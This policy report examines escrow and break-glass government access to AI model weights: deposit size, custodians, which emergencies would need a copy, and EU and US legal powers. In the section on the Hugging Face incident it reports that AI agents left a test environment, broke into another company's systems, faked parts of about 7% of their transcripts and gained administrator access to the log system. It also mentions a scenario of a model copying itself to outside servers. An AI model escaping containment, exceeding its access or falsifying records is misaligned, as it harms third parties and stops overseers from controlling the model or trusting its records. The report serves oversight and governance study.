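# Escrow and emergency access to AI model weights: design and governance

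## What weight escrow and break-glass access are

In weight escrow, the developer of an AI model places a sealed copy of the model with a third party, who releases it to a public authority only under agreed conditions. Break-glass access is a way of controlling that release. The copy normally stays sealed, but someone can open it quickly in an emergency, and every opening is recorded for later review. Escrow comes from commerce, and break-glass access comes from fire alarms and, later, computer security. Together, they would give a government a way to access a powerful model when the company that trained it cannot or will not help. No government appears to operate such an arrangement today.

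### Weights, and what a holder can do with them

An AI model is stored as a set of large files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, likens the weights to dials whose settings shape what the model produces. The weights and the code that runs them make up a usable model.

Most people use AI by sending text to a company's servers and getting text back, without access to the weights. The company can log or filter the exchange, or close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines without going through a company. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, list four things that access to a model may allow: sampling (getting outputs from it), inspecting it, fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) and modifying it. A holder of the weights who has the right code and hardware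 can do all four. Any holder can also copy the weights, which matters more for escrow than the other four abilities.

The power to alter a model matters because much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training. That tendency is stored in the weights, so anyone who holds them can try to train it away. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists making models that resist this kind of modification among the field's unsolved problems.

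A leaked copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the developer cannot delete it from a machine it does not control. Anthropic could disable Claude Fable 5 for all its customers after a US government order in June 2026 because the model was hosted and customers had accounts, not copies of the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) opens with this episode. Khawam writes that a developer loses control once it publishes the weights.

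Contracts do not restore that control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as a sign that legal terms give little practical security after publication. Kembery and colleagues add that people anywhere can keep sharing the files indefinitely, and that governments can no longer see who is using the model or for what. They are writing about deliberate public release, but use of a stolen model could be even harder to track, because a thief who keeps the files private gives nobody a reason to look.

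### The size of one deposit

The deposit is everything that goes into escrow: the weights and whatever else a stranger would need to run them. The weights are the bulk of it, and their size is easy to work out. Developers of closed models mostly keep the number of parameters (another word for the individual weights) to themselves, so an open model has to stand in. Mistral (2026), a French developer, gives its Mistral Large 4 a total of 1.05 trillion parameters. At two bytes for each parameter, a common storage format:

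1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes, or about 2.1 terabytes.

The model also has a 1.6-billion-parameter component for reading images. If the total does not already include this component, it adds 3.2 gigabytes, which is negligible here.

Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network, in this case 52 billion parameters, or about 5% of the total. A deposit still needs all the parameters, because different text uses different parts of the network. Its size also depends on how many bytes are used to store each parameter, which need not be two. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the published files of Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 gigabytes, or slightly under one byte per parameter. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 would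 take about one terabyte.

Either way, the deposit fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copying 2.1 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 28 minutes. Storage is therefore no obstacle to escrow, and the size of the files would do little to hinder theft.

The figure covers one version of one model, and versions change quickly. According to Mistral, three weeks of further training between the public preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. Within a month, a custodian given the preview version would have held a noticeably weaker model than the one released.

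### How escrow and break-glass access fit together

Ordinary escrow solves a problem of trust between two people. A house buyer does not want to pay before owning the house, and the seller does not want to sign it over before being paid, so a third party holds the money until the sale goes through.

Weight escrow has three parties as well. The developer is the company that trained the model and holds its weights. The custodian stores the deposit, or part of the means of opening it. The authority is the public body that may ask for access in an emergency. The custodian has to be independent of the other two for the arrangement to mean anything. A developer who kept the only sealed copy could refuse to produce it, or delete it; an authority that kept the copy itself would be bound by little more than its own promise not to look. (The word "escrow" has an awkward past in computing because of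 the Clipper chip, a US scheme of the 1990s for storing the keys to encrypted phone calls. There the deposit opened other people's conversations. Here it is the developer's own product.)

An escrow agreement also needs a trigger, which consists of a condition for opening the deposit and a decision that the condition has been met. In a house sale the trigger is a signature, but in an emergency someone has to judge, probably in a hurry, whether the condition has been met. Break-glass access is meant for such emergencies.

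Break-glass access is named after fire alarms kept behind a small pane of glass. The alarm is left alone on a normal day, but the pane breaks quickly in an emergency and shows afterwards that someone broke it. Hospitals use the same idea for patient records. A doctor who normally has no access to a record can open it in an emergency, and the system logs this for someone to check. Break-glass access is therefore normally closed, quick to open, and always reviewed afterwards. The first feature distinguishes it from ordinary access, the second from a court case, and the third from a back door.

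The two could be combined by keeping a copy of the weights in escrow under break-glass rules that set when and how it can be opened. The developer would encrypt the weights and deliver them to the custodian. The decryption key would be split into shares held by several other bodies, and enough of them would have to combine their shares to use it. If an emergency arose, perhaps months or years later, the authority would ask for access, and the people named in the agreement would decide whether the trigger condition had been met. If they agreed that it had, the holders would combine their key shares to open the deposit. The system would log what the authority did with the weights, and reviewers would later check the log.

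Reliable emergency access requires both escrow and a break-glass power. Without a fast way to open the escrow, nobody can reach the sealed copy until the emergency is over. If there is no escrowed copy, the authority has to ask the developer for the weights. This is on-demand access, which works as long as the developer still exists, can reach its own systems and is willing to cooperate.

Break-glass access moves much of the checking from before access to after it, which is a weakness when it protects a file such as model weights. Hospitals can tolerate this because the prospect of a review deters most snooping and one improper look at a record does limited damage. A reviewer who learns six weeks later that an official copied a set of weights onto a second drive can have the official punished, but cannot be sure of getting the copy back. An encrypted deposit carries much less of this risk,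 since a thief cannot use the weights without the key. The danger begins when the deposit is decrypted, and it depends heavily on whether the authority then receives the files or only supervised use of the model.

The nearest published proposal is "model locking", which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model, but nobody can use it outside authorised environments unless an oversight body grants the key. Like weight escrow, model locking uses an encrypted model and a key outside the developer's sole control. However, it restricts the developer in order to slow deployment and prevent unauthorised release, whereas escrow gives someone else access while the developer goes on using its own copy as before. Model locking also needs special chips, while a developer could encrypt an escrow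 deposit with ordinary software after training.

### What weight escrow is not

People could easily mistake several more familiar arrangements for weight escrow, because each either puts a copy of a model outside the developer's main servers or gives a government some power over it.

A backup is a second copy of the weights that the developer keeps for its own protection, for example in another data centre in case of fire. The developer can open, replace or erase it at will, and no outsider has any claim to it.

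Open release, by contrast, gives everybody a copy. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in late October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Escrow would be pointless for that version, since any government can download it. For some high-risk models, *Beyond the Binary* recommends a middle course in which only credentialed researchers can download the weights, following the example of biomedical collections such as the UK Biobank. Those researchers would hold working copies even when there is no emergency.

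Weight escrow most closely resembles commercial software escrow, which serves a customer. A bank that runs on a small supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an agent, who releases it to the bank if the supplier goes out of business, so that the bank can keep its software working. Weight escrow would use the same arrangement, but with a public authority in the customer's place, acting for a public purpose.

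Other arrangements give a government a say over a model without giving it a copy of the weights. One is a licence to deploy, which permits a company to put a model on the market or serve particular customers. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners while the US government approved access customer by customer, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

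A shutdown order takes a model out of use, while escrow would place a copy of it with the authority. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that members of the US House of Representatives proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Escrow and shutdown could conflict, because the sealed copy would survive the shutdown unless the order also covered it.

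Routine inspection comes closer, since outsiders get to work with the model. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, early access to new models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* says the companies would reportedly supply versions with some safeguards reduced or switched off, so that the testers could look for national security risks. This testing is scheduled, has the developer's cooperation, and does not require a declared emergency.

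Regulators can inspect a model without seeing its weights. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a test environment that runs a model inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that processes data its own operator cannot read. The system records every action of the model and the result of each compliance check in a tamper-resistant log. Several regulators can verify the log, but the weights stay hidden from all of them. For a regulator that only wants to know how a model behaves, this is much safer than holding a copy. However, the developer has to supply the model, and may not be available to do so in an emergency.

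### Whether any such arrangement exists

As of December 2026, searches of the web, news and research preprints found no law or developer policy that sets up weight escrow for a regulator. One may still exist, because broad searches can miss a clause deep in a statute or contract.

The policy literature is consistent with it. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists ways a government could restrict weights: bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, access through an interface only, staged release, and official review of a model's licence terms before release. The absence of escrow from this list is only weak evidence, because the agency was asking how to keep weights from spreading and had no particular reason to consider how a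 government might obtain them. The catalogue of open problems by Reuel and colleagues is more relevant. It includes third-party access to models, the prevention of model theft and "shared model governance", and a working escrow would need progress on at least the first two.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns the US government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, which he regards as a de facto licensing system, and that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that no specific statute binds the executive when it imposes sanctions on an AI company, and that the executive need not publish its reasons. Under those conditions,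 a company could agree to deposit its weights without the public knowing, though no public evidence suggests that any company has.

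## Which emergencies would require the weights

The case for weight escrow rests on four premises:

1. An authority can handle some emergencies only if it has the weights.
2. In some of those emergencies, the developer will be unable or unwilling to supply them in time.
3. An authority could open and use an escrowed copy in time.
4. The harm this averts is greater than the harm that another copy risks.

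All four claims have to hold. If the first is false, nobody needs the copy, and if the second is false, the authority can ask the developer. The third depends on how the custodian stores the deposit and how quickly someone can decide to open it. The fourth compares two risks. The first two are about emergencies, so they can be tested on cases.

Emergency planners have not asked for escrow so far. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three threats to US national security: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include hotlines, auditors inside AI companies, emergency drills and better protection of weights, but not a government copy of the weights. The paper is two years old and did not set out to compare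 ways of getting access, so the omission is only weak evidence that a copy is unnecessary. Still, it leaves anyone who thinks a copy is essential with the burden of showing why.

### Stop, examine, run or preserve

In an emergency, an authority may have to end a model's use, or examine the model to find out what it can do or why it did something. It may also have to run the model for a public purpose, such as defending computer networks, or preserve the model so that a working copy survives.

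| Emergency | What the authority must do | Is a stop order enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer is still serving a dangerous model | Stop it | Yes, if the developer controls every copy |
| An incident is under investigation | Stop the model, then examine it | Only for the first step |
| Thieves have copied the weights | Examine the model | No, because thieves would ignore the order |
| The developer has collapsed | Preserve the model, perhaps run it | No |
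| The developer refuses to help | Depends on what the authority wants | Yes, if it wants a shutdown |
| A country has lost access to a model | Run it | No, it needs the opposite |

The easiest case to decide is a dangerous model still in service, which doesn't require the escrowed weights because a second copy in a vault does not help switch off the first. The US order on Fable 5 took that model out of use without anyone handing over weights. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a request alone. By 8 July, the administration had cleared a broad launch.

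A stop order works only on copies that the developer controls and knows about. When OpenAI shut down a family of research models in July 2026, it reported finishing by the 23rd, then found and shut down another saved version on the 29th. A complete list of running copies would have helped where a sealed copy would not. The order also fails if a model has copied itself to someone else's servers, as the safety staff fear in one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios. Defenders would then want to examine the model to help them find and contain it.

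### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's July shutdown followed an incident that shows what investigators need. While OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of two models, AI agents running on them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. The team had begun to reconstruct the attack with its own open-source models before the two companies exchanged findings. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

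In its technical report, OpenAI dates its discovery of the incident to 19 and 20 July. On the 19th, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems. On the 20th, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI had an earlier chance to catch the problem when the tool raised an alert about a run of the same test on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.

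Escrow could not have helped during that first week, because an authority has to know whose deposit to open. OpenAI acted fairly quickly from 20 July. It stopped the test that day, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the main model involved, an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders then got to see. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, though they had only about 285 transcripts until they pointed out the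 gaps. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to sift the material.

OpenAI set the investigation period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text and allowed at most thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

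The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreement also excluded several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Whether a sealed copy of the weights would have helped depends on what investigators wanted to learn. To learn what the agents did, and in what order, they need logs. Running a model does not change its weights, so a copy taken before or after the attack would contain no trace of it. The logs were also at risk of tampering. METR found that agents had faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. Agents also had administrator access to the system behind the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI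 copied its contents. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but cannot rule it out. An outside custodian who received the logs as the system wrote them would have helped this investigation more than one who held the weights.

Investigators would have had to run the model again under varied conditions to find out whether the agents would have gone further. A copy of the weights would have helped, along with the tools and test environment, but an escrow scheme that collected models on release would not have held this one. OpenAI still had the weights, but the investigators lacked permission to use them. A legal right to supervised access would have met that need without a second copy.

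The origin of the behaviour would have been harder to trace. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another. The finished weights alone would not be enough to check this, and investigators would also need the training records and probably versions of the model saved during training.

Some readers thought the terms were far too restrictive. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* asked for editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after US air crashes, and suggested legislation for companies that refused. Access on these terms does not require escrow.

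However, OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and invited the investigators in, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a developer with more to hide would behave. METR admits that it worried, while editing, about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. A company that expected prosecution might delete a model instead of encrypting it. An order to preserve evidence would normally prevent this if it arrived in time. An escrowed copy would survive either way, which is the best argument for escrow in an investigation, but developers would have to deposit internal models as well as released ones.

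### Stolen weights

Theft seems an obvious case for needing the weights. A stop order is useless once a hostile actor has the model, and defenders want to know what it can do, how easily its safeguards can be removed and whether its attacks have recognisable features.

After a theft, however, the developer still has the original weights, and defenders can work with them on its machines if the company cooperates. They may not need the files for a first assessment. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The two governments' testing bodies published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. The developer had promised to release the weights by 27 July, so the testers may well have worked only through an interface.

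Full access to the weights would let defenders fine-tune the model as a thief might and see how dangerous it became. They could also do so without the developer watching, which matters if they suspect that an employee helped the thief. Escrow becomes necessary only if the attackers have also destroyed the developer's copies or locked the developer out of its systems, or if the developer will not help. Attackers could combine theft and sabotage in this way, but good backups would protect against most of the sabotage.

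### A developer that has collapsed

AI developers depend unusually heavily on investors' money. Woodward and Rogoyski consider them commercially fragile but think a failing developer would probably find a buyer. The weights would then pass to a new owner, perhaps through a bankruptcy court, and the law on such transfers is unsettled.

When a US company goes bankrupt, its property forms an "estate" from which it pays its creditors. It may be hard to say what an AI company's estate contains, because the company may have combined its own code with data, software or weights that it only licenses, according to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, points out that bankruptcy gives a company no better title to its assets than it had before. Someone who licensed training data to the company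 might therefore object to a sale of the model trained on that data.

Licences cause a second difficulty. Courts have held that a bankrupt company cannot transfer some non-exclusive licences without the licensor's consent, and they disagree about whether it can even keep them. In some parts of the United States, the company can keep such a licence if it does not intend to transfer it, while in others it cannot if the law would forbid a transfer, even when none is planned. So the files could survive intact, but the right to use something inside them could depend on where the company filed for bankruptcy.

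A developer's bankruptcy could also undermine an escrow agreement. Bankruptcy law lets a company reject burdensome contracts that are still in progress, so a bankrupt developer might try to reject the escrow agreement. The law also lets the company sell property free of other people's claims if certain conditions are met, so a buyer might argue that it had bought the weights free of the authority's right to them. It is unclear how a court would treat either argument. Morgan Lewis finds virtually no bankruptcy cases on AI assets, and says that the best-known one, Builder.ai, was more about alleged fraud. Chafetz and colleagues deliberately leave out companies that both develop models and provide them to customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

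This uncertainty is an argument for escrow, since a dispute over ownership could block access to the weights when somebody needed them. But the weights are unlikely to be lost, because they would be among the company's most valuable assets and its creditors would want them kept safe. The service is much more likely to fail, because servers cost money every hour and staff leave. If a hospital network depended on the model, it would need someone to run the model the next day, and escrowed weights would help only if another organisation had the machines and people ready.

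A government with a few weeks' warning could pay for the servers or bid for the company. Escrow would matter if the company collapsed suddenly or a new owner refused to continue the service. Of the emergencies considered here, collapse is the closest to what commercial software escrow is meant for, and it makes the second premise plausible without assuming bad faith.

### A developer that refuses

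The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department is a recent example of refusal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the two sides disagreed over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that such a conflict "does not arise when the government controls the weights". Its example is gpt-oss, a set of open-weight OpenAI models that an agency can run on isolated classified systems without dealing with OpenAI.

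This is true, but it is a weak argument for escrow. According to the same paper, the government accepted terms from OpenAI the day after it had rejected them from Anthropic. Because it could switch suppliers so quickly, it did not need Anthropic's weights. The dispute was also about which uses to allow, and there was no disaster to avert within days. If the government could open an escrow deposit in such a dispute, it could get around the developer's objections, and developers would see that before they agreed to deposit their weights.

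In an emergency, the authority could try to compel the developer. The Defense Production Act gives the US president powers over industry, and *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the most promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI. A developer's refusal would justify escrow only if no other model could meet the need and the authority could not enforce its demand in time.

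### A country cut off from a model

A developer may also be willing to help but legally forbidden to do so. The June 2026 order showed that users in allied countries can lose an American model overnight, as RUSI notes. In this case the stop order itself causes the emergency, and the affected country needs a model it can run. This is the clearest support for the second premise, because neither the developer's goodwill nor the country's own courts can restore access.

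Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Their fallback is mainly open-weight models, which a country can download before any crisis.

How much a country would lose by falling back on an open model depends on the task. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be somewhat smaller for ordinary customers. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that much defensive work, such as sorting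 through logs or reviewing code, does not need the best model. A country with only Kimi K3 could still do much of that work.

An escrowed copy of the better model could in principle make up the difference, but its location is a problem. If the copy is in the United States, the government that ordered the cut-off can also forbid its release. If it is abroad, the developer must have exported the weights beforehand, and the US government could have required a licence for that. A 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The next administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect, but the government still has the powers behind it.

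The country would therefore need advance permission from the government it wanted protection against. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the US could deny its GPS signal in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US.

### When another copy is worth the risk

Even if some emergencies do require an escrowed copy, the copy creates a danger of its own on every other day. A simple inequality compares the two. Let q be the yearly chance of an emergency in which only escrow helps in time, and B the loss that it would then avert. Let r be the added yearly chance that someone steals or abuses the extra copy, and L the loss that would follow. The average yearly benefit is q × B and the average yearly harm is r × L, so escrow pays only if

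q × B > r × L.

Nobody has measured these quantities. With invented values of 0.5% for q and 0.1% for r, the condition becomes 0.005 × B > 0.001 × L, so L must be less than five times B. For a copy that would avert a $10 billion loss, escrow is worthwhile only if theft or abuse of the copy would cost less than $50 billion. The scheme's running costs would lower that limit a little.

The first three premises determine q. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an emergency requiring the weights is 5% a year, that the developer fails to supply them in 20% of such cases, and that the escrowed copy is ready in time in half of those. Then q = 5% × 20% × 50% = 0.5%. If slow decisions or missing hardware delay starting the model, so that the copy is ready in time in only 10% of those cases, q falls to 0.1%, and escrow is worthwhile only if a theft would do less damage than the emergency.

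On the other side of the inequality, r includes only the added risk. A second target is less useful to spies who can already break into the developer. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites research by RAND, a US think tank, which found that even large investments in security might not keep the most capable states from stealing weights. But abuse by the authority is a new risk, which strong security at the developer does not reduce.

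The models that make B large are likely to make L large too. *Certified Safe* treats possession of a model's weights as equivalent to having trained the model, without the expense. For an older model that is no better than the open ones, theft would do little harm, but the authority would also gain little from escrow because it could download a substitute. Both L and B are higher for the most capable models, and one reason to expect L to rise faster is that the authority needs the model for one emergency, while a thief can keep using it for years.

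## How governments can reach weights today

The main alternative to escrow is on-demand access to the developer's own copy. It avoids the risk of an extra copy, and nobody has to keep a deposit up to date. The European Union has had detailed rules for such access since August 2026. The United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements, though two bills are before Congress and the president has some older powers over industry.

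### The EU's power to demand access

The current text of *Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models on either of two grounds. The Office, which supervises these models, can check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the documents it already has are not enough to tell. It can also investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Either way, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may then request access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

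*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, contains the European Commission's rules for applying Article 92. The rules mention weights, although the article itself does not. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the tools, components, conditions and deadline for access. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, and more if the evaluation needs it. The developer must not leave restrictions in place that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

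These terms are much stronger than the ones METR accepted at OpenAI, where the investigators could not query the main model. But they probably would not have applied to that model, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI never meant to release this one.

The Commission can also require a developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This makes sense for a test, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass them. It would be a poor rule for emergency access to weights, which depends on a record of every time someone accesses them. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log when the developer's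 is turned off.

Outside experts can run the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing one, the Commission must assess the expert's security and check for ties to AI developers, including shared ownership or staff and any contract in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain "appropriate security protocols" throughout the appointment. A developer can object to an expert it considers unsuitable. These rules may be enough for internal documents. A security lapse involving a full set of weights would be irreversible, but the Commission sets no particular standard for a machine that holds one.

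The Commission also could not use Article 92 to build up a store of models. Under Article 78 of the Act, authorities may request only what they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The regulation applies the same duty to outside experts. A weight escrow, however, would have to keep a copy before anyone had a use for it.

In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings against a developer. The Commission must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The power therefore doesn't cover a dangerous model whose developer has followed the rules. Since a market ban is only one example of an interim measure, the Commission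 might also try to order a developer to preserve its weights, but a court could find that the power doesn't extend that far.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. The detailed rules are about four months old, and neither they nor Article 92 require the Commission to announce a request for access, so a developer could have received one without the public knowing.

### Voluntary access in the United States

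President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber skills to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection, and it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It does not mention weights, so a developer could presumably comply by offering an interface. The timetable also depends on a planned release, which an internal prototype or a bankrupt company's model would not have.

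As of mid-October, the administration had not published the review framework that followed. Conner notes that it was unclear who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, allied testing bodies could lose access to American models before any emergency began. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the government's tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they are under review.

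Commentators disagree about whether a developer can refuse in practice. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime, citing the Fable 5 order and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress also considers it voluntary "in name only". Just Security, however, argues that the government could not lawfully require clearance before release without a statute, and that the order invokes none.

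Both views could be right, since a company may comply with a request that has no legal force if it expects refusal to bring other trouble, such as an export-control order like the one that removed Fable 5. An authority might use the same pressure to get weights. But this works only on a company that still has products to sell, so it would not work after a collapse.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also depends on developers' consent. Its first testing agreements, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, gave it access to major new models before and after release. A draft bill of June 2026 would have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The centre's staff have probably learned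 more about testing unreleased models than anyone else in the US government outside the intelligence agencies. In an emergency that experience would be useful, but a testing agreement would not oblige a developer to hand over its weights.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. These "embedded evaluators" could help with one problem from the Hugging Face incident, in which outside investigators arrived after the event and had to ask for missing transcripts. Evaluators already working in the building would know what records existed and which models were running. However, they would need the company's permission to use its systems. They could warn an authority that a developer was about to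 delete a model, if their contracts allowed it, but they could not stop the deletion.

### A bill that would let the government request weights

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) comes closest to a compulsory deposit. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to supply whatever the programme needed on request, and the bill lists model weights, code, training data and details of the model's design among the possible materials.

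A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Releasing the weights openly counts as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the programme that way.

The bill does not specify where the department would store weights, how it would protect them, or when it would have to return or delete them. The department could end up as both custodian and authority, the combination that escrow is supposed to prevent. It would also collect the weights for tests. The programme's tasks include contingency planning and options for nationalisation, but the bill gives the department no power to run a model for a public purpose such as keeping a hospital service going.

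S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### What "imminent catastrophic risk" triggers in the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must help make or release certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is one that is present or impending. Readers could easily mistake this language for an escrow trigger.

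If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a developer's work with a model poses such a risk, section 8 of the bill allows an order to suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. In the terms of the earlier table, this is a power to stop, and it does not let the Secretary demand the weights or run the model. Covering internal use would improve on the EU rules, because an order could reach a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

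Warnings could come from private verifiers, which the largest developers would have to hire to check their safety measures. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers would have a right to see the systems and records reasonably necessary for their work, subject to the developer's security rules. They might therefore have closer access to the weights than the government would.

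The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger left no time to give one. That order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order could then last 90 days and be renewed if the danger continued. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate breach could bring up to ten years in prison.

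An order would also bind the developer's successors, including a buyer of a bankrupt developer. But it might not cover a model that nobody was using. The definition of catastrophic risk includes the danger from storing a model, while section 8 requires that the danger come from the model's development, deployment or internal use. Section 8 would therefore seem not to cover a failed company that had left its weights on a badly protected server.

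Because such an order may depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", the Secretary might use one to obtain a deposit indirectly, by forbidding use of a model until the developer lodges a copy with a custodian. This would be hard to justify, because a second copy does not make the first one safer, and the Secretary must lift a restriction once the risk it addresses is no longer imminent. Other officials would find it harder still, because the bill makes section 8 the only route by which any federal body, including the president, may limit or put conditions on a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

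The July version would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including access to weights for audits and evaluations. A state could argue that an emergency deposit is neither an audit nor an evaluation, but it would risk a lawsuit.

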